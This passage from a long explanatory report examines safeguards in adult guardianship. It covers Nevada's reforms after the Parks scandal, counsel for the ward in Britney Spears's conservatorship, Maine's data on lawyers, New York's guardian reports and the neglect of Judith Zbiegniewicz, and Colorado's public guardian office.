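Parks held the first and last roles herself, so she earned money whenever her own allegation succeeded. The assessment was formally separate, but she controlled what the court saw of it. The court was also separate and had no stake in her fees, but it needed her. Norheim told the Review-Journal that the county relied on private guardians only because its public guardian, the official who serves people who have no one else, was underfunded.

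As a hypothetical example, suppose that a petitioner, a doctor and a judge would each support a needless guardianship one time in five. If they reach their views independently, all three will support it in only 1 case in 125 (⅕ × ⅕ × ⅕). If the doctor signs whatever the petitioner describes and the judge accepts whatever the doctor signs, all three will support it whenever the petitioner does, which is 1 case in 5, so the doctor and judge add no protection.

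### What Nevada changed

The Review-Journal published a series on the county's guardians in April 2015. By June, the Nevada Supreme Court had ordered an inquiry, and its commission met fifteen times. The court's *Final Report* (2016) recommended changes affecting all four roles.

Petitioners would have to prove by affidavit that someone had personally handed the adult the petition. Judges would need better evidence of incapacity and could call on investigators. Every adult facing guardianship would get a lawyer regardless of means, and a $1.50 increase in the fee for recording documents would help pay for this. The adult would attend every hearing unless there was a good reason not to. The judge would have to make a specific finding that nothing less restrictive would work. Guardians would need a court order to keep family and friends away, and the court might ask them for a care plan and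 a budget before appointing them.

The commission did not recommend a ban on petitioners becoming guardians. It tried to put more people between the request and the power instead.

Much of this was in place by the end of 2017. Courts were immediately appointing lawyers for adults facing guardianship, those adults had to come to court, and petitioners had to inform relatives and friends, according to KNPR (2017). Clark County moved guardianship cases from the hearing commissioner to judges and hired an investigator and a compliance officer. The attorney general's office set up a ten-person unit for financial fraud, which mattered because the police had tended to leave abuse by guardians to the civil courts. The Supreme Court made the commission permanent in 2017, and a statewide complaints hotline opened in March 2018.

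The report shows that open adult cases in Clark County fell from 8,737 in May 2015 to 2,805 in September 2016. New cases kept arriving at about the same rate, 66 a month before and 65 after, so the court must have closed or stopped counting roughly 7,000 files in 16 months. The drop is probably not the dramatic success it appears to be, because most of these were probably dead files, like the ones reporters found in Idaho in 1987, rather than cases of people who got their rights back.

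The Nevada Supreme Court's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) has better figures, covering Clark County for the year to May 2026. Judges granted 454 petitions for full guardianship, denied 34 and dismissed 5, while another 130 hearings ended in some other way. Judges granted 92 per cent of the petitions they decided, compared with 97 per cent in the Associated Press's national sample from the 1980s, but the two samples differ too much for the gap to prove anything.

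The evidence on notice is stronger. In 448 of the 454 successful cases, the first hearing came more than 20 days after the petition, which gives a family time to find out and object. Only 22 of the 944 guardianships that took effect that year were temporary, the kind a judge can grant without notice. A temporary order now expires unless the court holds a hearing within 10 days, and it can include only the powers needed to address an immediate risk. Judges also made 871 orders appointing lawyers. In 2016, a review by the county's own court had found that most wards had no lawyer (Lochhead, 2016).

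The assessment of capacity seems to have changed less. Judges appointed a state investigator only 29 times in the year, so the adult's lawyer is probably the main person testing the petitioner's medical evidence in most cases. These lawyers are short of money. In Elko County, a legal aid group spent about $150,000 on guardianship and related cases but received $62,430 from the county. Members of the commission said in May 2026 that some providers could not take more clients.

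The commission had also wanted judges to start from "special" guardianships, Nevada's version of the limited order. Clark County judges made 944 orders in the year, of which six were special guardianships. The other 938 were not all plenary, since 355 covered only personal decisions or only property. Even with an independent court and a lawyer for each adult, judges very rarely tailor the powers to the person.

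### Relatives who petition

The simplest remedy for Parks's conflict of interest would be to bar anyone from becoming guardian in a case they started. That would have stopped her from acting on her own leads. It would also stop Gloria's daughter Sonia, and most other families, from petitioning to become a relative's guardian, which the law usually encourages. In 2015, most wards in Clark County had a relative or friend as guardian, the Las Vegas Sun reported. Under a strict ban, those relatives and friends would have had to find someone else to file the petition, perhaps a cousin as a formality, or a stranger would have become guardian.

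Relatives can be bad guardians too. *Attorney General Laxalt Joins National Elder Fraud Sweep Announcement* (Nevada Attorney General's Office, 2018) describes a man who, as his father's guardian, took more than $88,000 from him, and a woman who provided public guardian services under contract to a rural county and pleaded guilty to misconduct over withdrawals from a ward's account. Separating the petitioner from the guardian would not have prevented either theft.

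A narrower rule that barred paid guardians, but not relatives, from nominating themselves would fit the problem better. A business can petition every week, about strangers, and earns more each time it wins, whereas a daughter normally petitions once, about someone she knows. But a hospital could still file the petition and name the paid guardian who had been courting its social workers. The rule would only work if the court chose the paid guardian itself, for example by taking the next name on a list.

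It also matters who is on the list. In 2016, Parks left Nevada and abandoned dozens of wards, and the already overburdened public guardian's office had to take them on. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens* reported that when legislators proposed annual licences and regular audits for private guardians, one guardian warned that the bill would probably put the profession out of business. Barbara Buckley, who ran the local legal aid centre, defended regulation by pointing out that the state already regulated barbers. Nevada later required private guardians to be licensed, and a Nevada Supreme Court guide for judges now lists unlicensed private guardians among the problems to report.

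Background checks cost little, but they catch only people with something on record, so they miss guardians who first offend after being appointed. Before the reforms, Nevada did no checks of its own and relied on a private certification body. Undercover agents from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had obtained certificates from that body with fake identification. A check might have raised questions about Patience Bristol, who became a certified guardian in 2012, two years after emerging from bankruptcy. She stole at least $200,000 from four wards.

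Fees are harder to fix because guardians who are paid from the ward's estate have a reason to look for wards with money. Aviv thought guardians in Clark County were doing this. People without money are left to the public guardian. Requiring a judge to approve each bill makes overcharging less profitable, but guardians still have a reason to seek out wealthy wards. A salaried public guardian has no such reason, which is the best argument for the statewide office the commission proposed. But that office would need funding, and if it had too many wards, it might neglect them even if it didn't steal from them.

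Hoskin and Norheim said in 2015 that they lacked the money and staff to prevent exploitation. Their case is less convincing because Washoe County, which includes Reno and had about a thousand wards, paid for a compliance officer by reorganising its existing budget. Its chief judge, David Hardy, also narrowed guardians' authority, and advocates for the elderly credited him with greatly reducing complaints. Clark County had several times as many cases, so the same savings might not have covered as much of its caseload.

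Adults can also settle part of the conflict in advance by naming the guardian they want. A daughter who petitions to become her mother's guardian is much less worrying if her mother chose her before becoming ill. The commission recommended letting people store these nominations in the Lockbox, a state registry for documents such as advance medical instructions. In 2026, a working group reported that hospitals did not routinely check the Lockbox, so a nomination can go unread while a social worker looks for a guardian.

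Hospitals have since become interested in avoiding guardianship altogether. In May 2026, Nevada's commission discussed a proposal for substitute decision-makers who could act for patients without a power of attorney. Some members stressed how hard it is for a hospital to find anyone with authority in an urgent case. Others feared a parallel system outside the court's supervision. A faster route would help patients who need treatment urgently, but it would also let a hospital obtain consent from a substitute without a judge reviewing the case.

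## Counsel for the ward: Britney Spears's conservatorship

Nevada's reformers gave every adult facing guardianship a lawyer. The singer Britney Spears had one throughout her conservatorship in Los Angeles, which lasted from 2008 to 2021. But the court rejected the lawyer she wanted and appointed another, who represented her for all but the last four months.

### The hearing of February 2008

On Friday 1 February 2008, while Spears was in a psychiatric ward, court commissioner Reva Goetz gave Spears's father, James, temporary control of her personal affairs. James and a lawyer, Andrew Wallet, also took control of her money. On Monday 4 February, Adam Streisand, a lawyer who specialised in disputes over large estates, told the court that Spears had hired him.

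Streisand had spoken to Spears for 30 minutes on the Saturday and briefly on the Monday, according to MTV's *Britney Spears' 'Lawyer' Ejected From Courtroom After Judge Doesn't Recognize Him*. Samuel Ingham, whom the court had appointed, had spoken to her for 15 minutes on the Sunday. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, reported that he told Goetz that Spears did not understand the proceedings and that "she lacks the capacity to retain counsel". Goetz refused to recognise Streisand and sent him out of the courtroom.

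The rest of the hearing took place in private. Coleman, a reform advocate, writes in the essay *Capacity to Retain Counsel* that nobody testified and that the court relied on a doctor's report, which no lawyer of Spears's choosing could challenge.

Streisand told the court that Spears was estranged from her father and did not want him as her conservator, and he proposed that a bank and her business manager look after her money instead. He objected to the choice of conservator rather than to the conservatorship, so the court could have heard his argument even if she plainly needed a conservator.

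After Spears left hospital, she met Streisand again. His firm, Loeb & Loeb, then told Access Hollywood that he would not represent her because court orders prevented her from hiring a lawyer of her own choice. Later that year, lawyers in a Florida lawsuit wanted to question her under oath and argued that she seemed well in public. Goetz protected her from questioning because "the capacity issue remains open", Access Hollywood reported, although the court had not treated the issue as open when Spears wanted a lawyer.

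### Ingham's thirteen years

Ingham never asked the court to end the conservatorship, according to iHeartRadio. In 2020, however, he asked Judge Brenda Penny to remove Spears's father, James, as conservator, and told the court that Spears would not perform again while her father was in charge. Penny kept James Spears but made Bessemer Trust, a wealth manager, his co-conservator for Spears's finances, Court TV reported.

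Spears had worked through most of these years. *AB 1194 (Low)* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a reform bill, lists her hit records, tours and long residency in Las Vegas. The committee put her estate at under $3 million in 2008 and about $60 million in 2021. Streisand had told the court in 2008 that Spears had $40 million, so it is unclear how much of the growth was due to her conservators.

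Although Spears had been represented for thirteen years, the committee's analysis for a hearing on 22 June 2021 noted that it was "not clear that she wants out of the conservatorship". The day after the hearing, she asked Penny to end it.

Spears testified that she had not known she could petition to end the conservatorship. She also said that her lawyer, Ingham, had advised her to keep to herself what the conservators had done to her, according to *Britney Spears’ attorney asks to resign from conservatorship case* (Houston's Eagle). Ingham did not comment, and legal privilege protects his conversations with her, so outsiders can't tell whether he failed to explain her rights, or explained them and thought a petition would fail.

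Spears also accused her father of abusing his position. He called for an investigation and said that Jodi Montgomery, who had become conservator of his daughter's personal affairs in September 2019, was responsible for her care. Snopes' *Judge Denies Request To Remove Father from Britney Spears’ Conservatorship* (2021) noted that some of the allegations concerned earlier years.

Ingham filed to resign on 6 July. Eight days later, Penny let Spears hire Mathew Rosengart, a former federal prosecutor (ABA Journal, *Britney Spears succeeds in move to hire own lawyer in conservatorship case*). The court thus accepted that a person under a conservatorship could choose her own lawyer. Penny suspended James Spears as conservator of the estate on 29 September and ended the conservatorship on 12 November, without ordering a new psychological evaluation.

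Rosengart got the conservatorship ended within four months of replacing Ingham, who had not tried to end it in thirteen years as Spears's lawyer. But he took over after her testimony had become national news, and in September her father himself asked the court to end the conservatorship. This doesn't prove that Streisand would have won in 2008, when Spears was in hospital, but it suggests that someone should have asked the court to end the conservatorship much sooner.

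### Choosing a lawyer without capacity

Goetz's decision was circular. A petition alleges that an adult lacks capacity, and the adult wants to hire a lawyer to dispute this. If the court decides that she lacks the capacity to hire one, it accepts part of the allegation before anyone has tested it and excludes the lawyer who would have challenged it.

Coleman proposes separating two questions. The first is whether the adult has a basic understanding of who this lawyer is and what lawyers do, and has chosen the lawyer voluntarily. Anyone who wants to remove the lawyer would have to prove otherwise. The second is whether the adult can agree to a fee. If she can't, she keeps the lawyer and the court sets a reasonable fee.

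This already had some basis in California law. In 1939, an appeal court treated legal help in regaining capacity as a "necessary", like food and shelter, so the ward's estate owes a reasonable price for it even if the ward could not make a binding contract. Coleman also quotes a 2019 report by an advisory committee of the state's Judicial Council, which found no legal support for the view that an adult facing conservatorship is necessarily unable to choose a lawyer.

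Letting adults choose their own lawyers carries a risk, because someone who is exploiting an adult can also choose the adult's lawyer. Streisand later made this argument himself when he represented relatives of a man under conservatorship, in a case Hill describes in *‘Free Britney’ Precedent in Play*. He argued that the man's supposed lawyers were working under the influence of the man's second wife. When Streisand questioned him, the man could not say who the lawyers were or why they were there. The appeal court ruled that they could not represent him.

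That man would have failed Coleman's first question. Spears might have passed it in 2008, since she had given Streisand a clear instruction about her father, although the only evidence of that instruction is Streisand's account.

### What the lawyer should tell the court

When Ingham took the case, California had not settled what an appointed lawyer should argue. The statute required lawyers to represent the adult's "interest", and some courts expected them to report both what the client wanted and what would be best for them. Coleman points to a Los Angeles rule that also required the lawyer to help the court resolve the case. In their training slides, three California practitioners recall a practice of "winks and nods to the court" (Schmuck, Heisler and Schmitt, *Who's On First*, 2025).

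The slides' invented client, Connie, is useful for comparing the two roles. She is an 83-year-old widow who runs a company worth $170 million. Her memory is fading, and she recently almost invested in a plan to farm on Venus. An employee has persuaded her to leave him a third of her fortune and to nominate him as her conservator. Her son petitions to be conservator instead. Connie's doctor reports cognitive decline and says she is susceptible to undue influence, but won't say whether she can make medical or financial decisions. Connie tells her lawyer, Rachel, that she doesn't want a conservator. While visiting her, Rachel sees empty detergent boxes on all the dining-room chairs.

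If Rachel is client-directed counsel, she tells the judge that Connie opposes the petition. She argues that the son has not proved incapacity by clear and convincing evidence, since even Connie's doctor would not say she lacks capacity. If Connie agrees, Rachel might propose requiring a second signature on large payments. She should warn Connie privately about the employee. But she should not tell the court about the detergent boxes, because California lawyers must keep their clients' secrets except to prevent crimes likely to cause death or serious injury.

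A guardian ad litem would tell the judge about the boxes and the employee. He would probably recommend an examination by a specialist and, if that went badly, a neutral professional as conservator. He would report Connie's objection, but only as one factor for the judge to consider.

The judge may learn of the danger either way. In the slides, a court investigator also interviews Connie, who insists her memory is fine and then asks him why a box of detergent is looking at her.

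### The case for best-interests representation

One good reason to want a lawyer who argues for the client's welfare is that some adults can't communicate any wish, so a client-directed lawyer has no instructions to follow. A California bill introduced in 2021 would have required the court to discharge the lawyer in that situation and appoint a guardian ad litem, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

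Other adults express a wish that came from somebody else. If Connie asks for the employee as her conservator, Rachel may present his plan to the judge more persuasively than he could. The client also bears the consequences if the lawyer wins. A lawyer who knows that a client keeps leaving the gas on may find it hard to justify saying nothing about it while arguing that she should live alone.

Under the Uniform Act, the lawyer for a client who can't communicate must argue for the client's wishes as far as the lawyer can reasonably find them out, and otherwise for the least restrictive result consistent with the client's interests. Judges do need to know about risks, as the other objections show, but the petitioner, the doctor and the court visitor can all tell them. If the adult's lawyer does the same, nobody is left to dispute what the others say.

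Lawyers also have no special skill in judging someone's welfare or capacity. After talking to his client for 15 minutes in a psychiatric ward, Ingham told the court that she could not hire a lawyer. And clients who know that their lawyer may report what they say have a reason to stop confiding, which weakens any defence.

Client-directed counsel is therefore the better default. If the adult can't communicate, or someone seems to be controlling her, the court can appoint a guardian ad litem as well. This adds the cost of a second professional, which the adult often has to pay.

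### Who pays

The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported reformers' complaints that Spears was paying more than $1 million a year to professionals, including people she had tried to replace and the lawyers helping them stay.

One reason to charge the ward for both sides' lawyers is that a daughter who defends a necessary guardianship is acting for her mother's benefit and may not be able to afford a lawyer herself. But a guardian who expects the ward to pay has little reason to settle, and the ward pays for every extra hour both lawyers work.

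The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Utah applies different RTC standards for certain guardianships / conservatorships* (2025) sets out Utah's general rule, which shows the incentives that legal fees create. The adult pays for her own lawyer unless she and her parents are indigent. If the court appoints the petitioner as guardian, she also owes the petitioner's reasonable legal fees. If the petition has no merit, the petitioner pays.

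Suppose each side's lawyer costs $10,000. An adult who defeats a baseless petition pays nothing, but one who contests a petition and still gets a guardian owes $20,000. She would owe the same if her lawyer persuaded the judge to grant a limited order instead of the plenary one the petitioner wanted. The rule deters groundless petitions but makes it expensive to contest an overbroad one.

In 2021, California let conservators charge the estate for unsuccessfully opposing a petition only if they had acted in good faith and in the ward's best interests. Most conservators can claim that they did, so the exception may allow many of the charges the rule is meant to prevent. Judges must also approve the fees of the ward's own lawyer. The legal blog California Attorney's Fees reported that in March 2026 a California appeal court let an appointed lawyer collect fees for work on the conservatorship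 but not for a separate lawsuit. An heir, who had a personal reason to preserve the estate, had challenged the fees.

An appointed lawyer may also hope for more work from the same judge, and so has a reason not to cause trouble. Courts can reduce this incentive by appointing the next person on a list. According to Schmuck and colleagues, Alameda County does this for guardians ad litem, while neighbouring Contra Costa County selects them individually.

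### The law since the Spears case

California changed its law within months of the Spears hearing, and the change took effect in January 2022. The court must now appoint a lawyer for any adult who has none and doesn't plan to hire one, including when the adult wants to end a conservatorship or remove the conservator. It must accept the lawyer the adult prefers unless that lawyer has a conflict of interest or can't provide zealous advocacy. Under the text published by FindLaw, the lawyer's role is to be a "zealous, independent advocate representing the wishes of their client". Streisand welcomed the right to choose but complained that the legislature had not explained what counts as a conflict.

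Pennsylvania now requires courts to appoint a lawyer for any adult without one, at the first hearing and when someone later asks to change or end the guardianship. The lawyer must argue for what the client wants, meet the client promptly and certify to the court that they have met. The same lawyer may not serve as guardian ad litem, according to a summary by the law firm Offit Kurman, *Major Guardianship Reform in Pennsylvania Strengthens Due Process and Oversight*. In Utah, the lawyer's role normally ends when the court appoints a guardian, but the court must generally appoint a lawyer again before it rules that the ward has recovered.

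In 2025 Utah narrowed the right to counsel for adults with a "severe intellectual disability". Its ordinary rule already let a judge proceed without a lawyer for an adult who was the petitioner's son or daughter and had no more than $20,000, but only if no volunteer lawyer was available within 60 days and a court visitor had reported. The new law extends the exception to the petitioner's grandchildren and siblings and drops the volunteer lawyer and court visitor conditions. The judge must still be satisfied that the adult doesn't need a lawyer.

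The new exception covers only adults with $2,000 or less. Many of the adults in question will still qualify, because Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled people with little money, generally has the same limit on savings.

LegiPlex's *Guardianship Amendments* (2025) shows that a signed letter or report from a doctor or psychologist is enough to bring an adult under the new procedure, and that the court must then prefer a full guardianship. An adult whose diagnosis is wrong may therefore have no lawyer to challenge the letter, which is much the same circular problem that Spears faced. However, a parent whose adult child has never been able to speak or live alone may see a lawyer as a pointless expense.

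The Disability Law Center, a Utah advocacy group, sued to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Guardianship Law for Mentally Disabled People Survives Suit* (2025) reported that a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2025 because the group lacked standing and had sued the wrong people. The group sued again in December. ACLU of Utah's *Disability Law Center v. Cox* (2025), the plaintiffs' account, claims that adults under the new procedure "functionally lose" any right to representation. This is an overstatement, because the court must still appoint a lawyer unless the adult meets every condition for going without one.

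Washington narrowed its right to counsel in 2026 to adults who object to the petition, the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel reports. This saves money on uncontested cases, but some adults won't know they have grounds to object until a lawyer explains the petition. In April 2026, Alaska's legislature was considering a bill to stop appointing lawyers automatically for adults who can't afford one. A Michigan bill would instead provide lawyers for wards who object to leaving their homes.

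### Do lawyers change the outcome?

There seems to be no good study of this. The best available figures come from Disability Rights Maine, an advocacy group that collected information on 2,334 cases filed between 2019 and 2021, according to Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024). The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel gives its results for 2021:

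| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| No guardianship | 33% | 21% |
| Full guardianship | 56% | 76% |
| Share of guardianships that were full | 84% | Almost 96% |

About 12 points of the 20-point gap in full guardianships come from cases that ended without a guardian. The other 8 come from narrower orders.

Maine did not assign lawyers at random, because its courts appoint one if the adult asks, the visitor recommends it, the judge thinks it necessary or the adult wants to contest the case. Adults who can ask for a lawyer and object to a guardian are probably less impaired, so more of them would have avoided guardianship even without one. Over 90 per cent of adults with developmental disabilities had no lawyer, and over 90 per cent of their cases ended in guardianship.

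Even if lawyers made no difference, the mix of cases alone could produce a gap slightly larger than the 12 points in Maine. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 adults have developmental disabilities. Of these 600, 10 per cent have lawyers, and 90 per cent get guardians whether or not they have a lawyer. Of the other 400, 190 have lawyers, and 60 per cent get guardians, again with or without a lawyer. Then 168 of the 250 adults with lawyers get guardians (67 per cent), compared with 612 of the 750 without (82 per cent).

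The invented figures show that Maine's results can't settle the question, not that its lawyers were useless. The group that collected the data also campaigns against guardianship, according to The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime*. That matters more for an explanation of the results than for a count of who had a lawyer. A better study would compare similar cases before and after a state began appointing lawyers for everyone.

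Any such study would also need to measure what the lawyers did. In 2026, Maine's highest court ruled that people under guardianship have a right to effective counsel. The case concerned a disabled man who had tried to end his guardianship and said his lawyer had let him down. A director at Disability Rights Maine said the ruling sets out how wards can challenge their lawyers' performance (Bousquet, 2026, *Maine Supreme Court rules people in guardianships, conservatorships have right to effective*). A ward may need another lawyer to bring such a challenge.

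## Reports to the court: New York's guardianship system

A lawyer can dispute the case for appointing a guardian at the first hearing, but in many states the lawyer's work ends there. After that, the court learns about the ward mainly from reports that the guardian writes. Article 81 of New York's Mental Hygiene Law sets detailed rules for these reports. Legislators passed it in the early 1990s after investigators found guardians abusing, neglecting and defrauding wards. In 2024, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that a woman had lived for years with rats and no reliable heating while her guardian told the court that her home suited her.

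### What the guardian must report

A guardian must file the first report within 90 days of taking office. According to the text published by FindLaw, a guardian who controls property must list all of it, say where any will is kept and explain the plan for managing the money. A guardian with power over personal decisions must describe visits to the ward and set out a plan for medical, dental, mental health and social care.

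After that, the guardian reports every May. The New York State Senate's *Annual report* gives the required contents, which include:

- where the ward lives, and whether the home is the one best suited to the ward's needs
- major changes in the ward's health or medication, and the date of the last visit to a doctor
- a statement on the ward's condition and abilities from a doctor, social worker or similar person who examined the ward in the previous three months
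- the past year's treatment and the plan for the next year
- the ward's social life, skills and needs
- accounts of the ward's money, including anything the ward earned
- any facts suggesting that the guardianship should end or change

The guardian must visit the ward at least four times a year, according to the New York State Senate's *Duties of guardian*. In *In re Sutkowy*, reproduced by Midpage, an appeals court held that if the guardian is a public agency, its head can send staff instead.

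A court examiner, usually a private lawyer, then has 30 days to examine each report. The New York State Senate's *Examination of initial and annual reports* lets examiners question the guardian and other witnesses under oath. If a report is missing, the examiner demands that the guardian file it within 15 days. If the guardian ignores the demand, the judge can cut their pay or remove them, unless they acted in good faith. The ward's estate pays for the examination if the estate is worth $5,000 or more. Otherwise, the city or county pays.

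### What a report can't show

Supervising a guardian takes four steps, and New York assigns only three of them to anyone.

| Step | Who does it in New York | What it can bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the report | The guardian | A guardian who has stopped reporting |
| Checking it for gaps and errors | The court examiner | Missing items, sums that don't add up, odd spending |
| Verifying it against evidence from someone other than the guardian | Nobody, as a routine | False or mistaken claims about the ward's life |
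| Enforcing the guardian's duties | The judge, usually at the examiner's request | Nothing new, but it can stop the harm |

Most of the May report is the guardian's own account. A bank statement can confirm that the guardian paid the rent, but not that the heating works. A doctor or social worker also provides a statement, but it covers the ward's condition, and a doctor who sees the ward in an office may learn nothing about her home. The guardian must normally mail the ward a copy of the report, so a ward who can read it and knows whom to tell could contradict it. The law also relies on guardians to volunteer facts suggesting that the guardianship should end, even though a paid guardian would then lose the fee.

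### Judith Zbiegniewicz's apartment

Judith Zbiegniewicz suffered from depression and anxiety and had depended on her father all her adult life. When he died, he left her the family house in Queens, with a debt of $266,532.95 on it. Someone worried about her called the city in November 2008. She had $459.88 in the bank, and the city asked a court to appoint a guardian. From about 2013 her guardian was New York Guardianship Services (NYGS), a Brooklyn company with about 400 wards, which took $450 a month from her account.

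NYGS told the court that Zbiegniewicz was doing well and that her apartment was the "best and only place for her", according to ProPublica's *How One Woman Endured a Decade of Neglect*. The building's roof had partly collapsed, and she had complained of bedbugs in her mattress and rats gnawing her kitchen chairs. On the night before Thanksgiving in 2018, she stuffed towels under a door to keep out the cold and wrote to NYGS that she had no heat and couldn't cook.

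NYGS's internal records also showed Zbiegniewicz's complaints, ProPublica reported. An examiner could have discovered the problem by asking her, or by asking NYGS for its correspondence with her. Two examiners handled her case, and neither questioned her spending. One of them told ProPublica that nothing in the finances pointed to improper payments. The examiner may have been right, because a guardian's accounts can record rent accurately without showing that the apartment is in terrible condition. The same examiner had filed no reviews for four years of the guardianship.

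Zbiegniewicz and her husband later spent a night on the streets, moved into a city shelter and found affordable housing on their own. She said that when she called the judge, Lee Mayersohn, his secretary referred her back to NYGS. Mayersohn finally heard from her in person in June 2024, at a hearing on the company's accounts, three months after ProPublica published her story. In August he found that NYGS had provided "minimal services, if any" and ordered it to return $5,400 (Pearson, 2024, *Judge Orders Guardianship Firm to Return Thousands*).

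The order covered fees from January 2019 to July 2022. If NYGS charged $450 in each of those 43 months, it collected $19,350, and she got back about 28 per cent of that. Mayersohn also told the bank that owned the building to honour an earlier $5,000 settlement with her. ProPublica later reported that the couple's total compensation was nearly $13,000.

Jake Pearson, the ProPublica reporter, read hundreds of pages of court records, obtained internal company documents and interviewed wards, lawyers and former NYGS employees. The former employees directed him to Zbiegniewicz as an example of the company's failures, so her case was not chosen at random. ProPublica then identified more than a dozen similar cases at NYGS. These cases show that the court repeatedly missed serious neglect, but not how common neglect is among the company's wards.

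NYGS called the reporting misguided and inaccurate but gave no details, and said it could not discuss individual clients. It also said court examiners scrutinised its reports and would address any problems. For four years, there was no sign that an examiner had done so in Zbiegniewicz's case.

### Too few examiners, and judges who overrule warnings

In 2024, New York had 28,619 people under guardianship. New York City had 17,411 of them, with 157 examiners and just over a dozen judges, or about 111 wards per examiner and more than 1,000 per judge. Reviews are supposed to happen every year but could take several years.

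ProPublica blames this partly on examiners having no deadline, but the statute gives them 30 days. It sets no penalty for examiners who miss the deadline, whereas a guardian who doesn't file a report can be removed.

Pay seems to be a bigger problem. Examiners earn a few hundred dollars per case each year, and before a small rise in 2019 their pay had not gone up for 14 years. If an examiner gets $300 for a case and spends five hours on it, reviewing 111 wards would take 555 hours, or about 14 working weeks, which is manageable for a part-time job. But the pay would be $60 an hour, which is little for a New York lawyer, and a three-hour trip to see each ward would reduce it to $37.50. Examiners therefore earn less per hour if they are thorough.

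The court also has fewer clerks to review the examiners' reports before they go to a judge. The state's courts laid off more than 400 people, including clerks, after budget cuts in 2011.

Some guardians file their accounts late, and others don't file at all. Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick, then at Hunter College, studied financial reporting in 14 New York counties. On Long Island, first accounts arrived an average of 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk, and 22 per cent of the Nassau files and 29 per cent of the Suffolk files contained no account, according to Newsday's *Review of guardians finds financial reports lag*. Reporters had found similar gaps across the country in 1987. An examiner can easily spot a missing account, so gaps this large suggest that nobody was pursuing the guardians who didn't file.

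Even a truthful report helps only if somebody acts on it. One New York guardian told the court that for a year it had not known where its ward was. Its case managers had gone to her apartment but had never gone inside. A utility worker eventually found her body there.

Judges have also failed to act on clear warnings. Over a decade, one popular guardian controlled the money and health care of more than 100 people and used a company called Beacon to provide services to some of them. Several people, including a lawyer, another guardian and a judge, raised concerns, and some warned that she could be enriching herself at her wards' expense. ProPublica found that the judge in charge played down or overruled the concern each time. More examiners would not have helped these wards. Some of the judges' reluctance to remove a guardian may come from the difficulty of finding a replacement, since so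 few guardians are willing to take cases.

### What has changed in New York

The courts responded first, announcing in late 2024 a special counsel for guardianship and a statewide coordinating judge to oversee reforms. A court spokesperson also said an inspector general was investigating a guardian who had spent more than half of her ward's savings on care from her own business, according to ProPublica's *Courts Appoint Special Counsel to Oversee Reform of New York's Troubled Guardianship* (2024).

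By early 2025, the state attorney general was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations, including NYGS. The inquiry does not seem to have produced a public result yet. An inquiry about a decade earlier shows why punishing a guardian may not be enough. The attorney general's office found that Integral Guardianship Services had improperly lent its executives hundreds of thousands of dollars while wards stayed in nursing homes unnecessarily. Integral repaid the loans and agreed to reforms, but it closed a few years later, leaving hundreds of wards without a guardian. Some of them went to NYGS, which had been co-founded by Integral's former director of judicial compliance, who was not named in the attorney general's lawsuit.

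The legislature's main proposal was the Good Guardianship Act, which Assembly member Charles Lavine introduced in December 2025. It would have provided $15 million a year for nonprofit guardians to serve people who could not afford one and had no relatives or friends to take the role. The nonprofits would have had to be in good standing with a state regulator, and an outside contractor would have reviewed their plans and funding requests, ProPublica reported.

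The extra money could have made neglect less likely. NYGS has had more than 83 wards per employee, while researchers regard anything above 20 as a warning sign. If a caseworker costs $100,000 a year and looks after 20 people, $15 million would pay for caseworkers for 3,000 wards for a year. But the court would not have learned from reviewing a nonprofit's plans whether a particular ward had heating.

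Lavine expected the bill to pass because it had no opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul left guardianship out of her proposed $260 billion budget, even though the bill followed recommendations from her task force. The Senate version went back to the Finance Committee on 27 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York state good guardianship act* (2026). It did not pass that session, and CELJ, an advocacy group for older people, lists it as a priority for 2027 in its *2026 End of Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

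Both houses passed Karilyn's Law in 2026, which would make it harder for guardians to keep relatives away from a ward. The New York State Senate's *Senator Palumbo Authored Guardianship Reform Bill Clears Both Chambers* presents it as a protection for families. It would also help courts, because relatives who visit can contradict a guardian's false report, though it would do little for wards without relatives.

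### A public guardian in Colorado

Some New Yorkers want the state to run a guardianship agency. An advisory committee to the courts proposed one costing $72 million. DeCicco and Smith's *Out of Sight, Out of Rights* discusses a resolution the New York City Council adopted calling for a statewide public guardian. Such an agency would avoid the conflict of interest over fees that Nevada's private guardians had, but Colorado's experience suggests that it would still need supervision.

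Colorado legislators created the Office of Public Guardianship in 2017 for people who had no one else to act as their guardian. They expected donations to bring in $1.7 million, but the office collected about $2,000 in two years, according to Colorado Politics' *A new day*. From 2019, probate fees provided about $800,000 a year, and the office began taking referrals in 2020. Most of its guardians left within a year, many complaining of a toxic workplace. Seven of the 11 guardians it listed at the end of 2024 had left by 19 January 2025.

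More than two dozen of the office's first 80 clients died within three years. Most clients who died were old and medically fragile, so many of these deaths may have had nothing to do with the guardians. But some were in their twenties or thirties, and the office released little beyond clients' ages, so outsiders could not tell whether better care would have saved anyone.

Colorado had witnesses who didn't depend on the guardian's reports. Denver Health, the hospital system that sent the guardianship office the most cases, told a state hearing in 2022 that one guardian had physically confronted a client and that the office had effectively abandoned another, who died. In 2024, seven former guardians asked the governor for an audit. One said the governor's office sent a form letter and never followed up. Several partner agencies, including Denver Health, had meanwhile stopped sending cases,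 which protected future patients but not people already in the office's care.

The failure in Colorado was therefore mostly one of enforcement. The director resigned in 2025, and that November the board hired Amelia Milton McKeon, who had helped start Florida's public guardianship programme. The head of a nonprofit that had been taking the office's cases says that working with it is now much better. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the wards are better off. A 2026 law also expands the office's job by giving it a role as emergency guardian for some criminal defendants whom courts find unfit for trial and unlikely to recover.

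### Audits and visits

Minnesota concentrates on checking how conservators handle money. Conservators file their accounts online, and a central team of court auditors reviews them, so small counties do not have to find their own examiners. Specialists who read accounts every day should notice an inflated bill more easily than a lawyer who reads a few dozen a year. In *Ensuring Trust* (2018), the Senate Special Committee on Aging also urged courts to work with financial monitoring companies that flag suspicious transactions.

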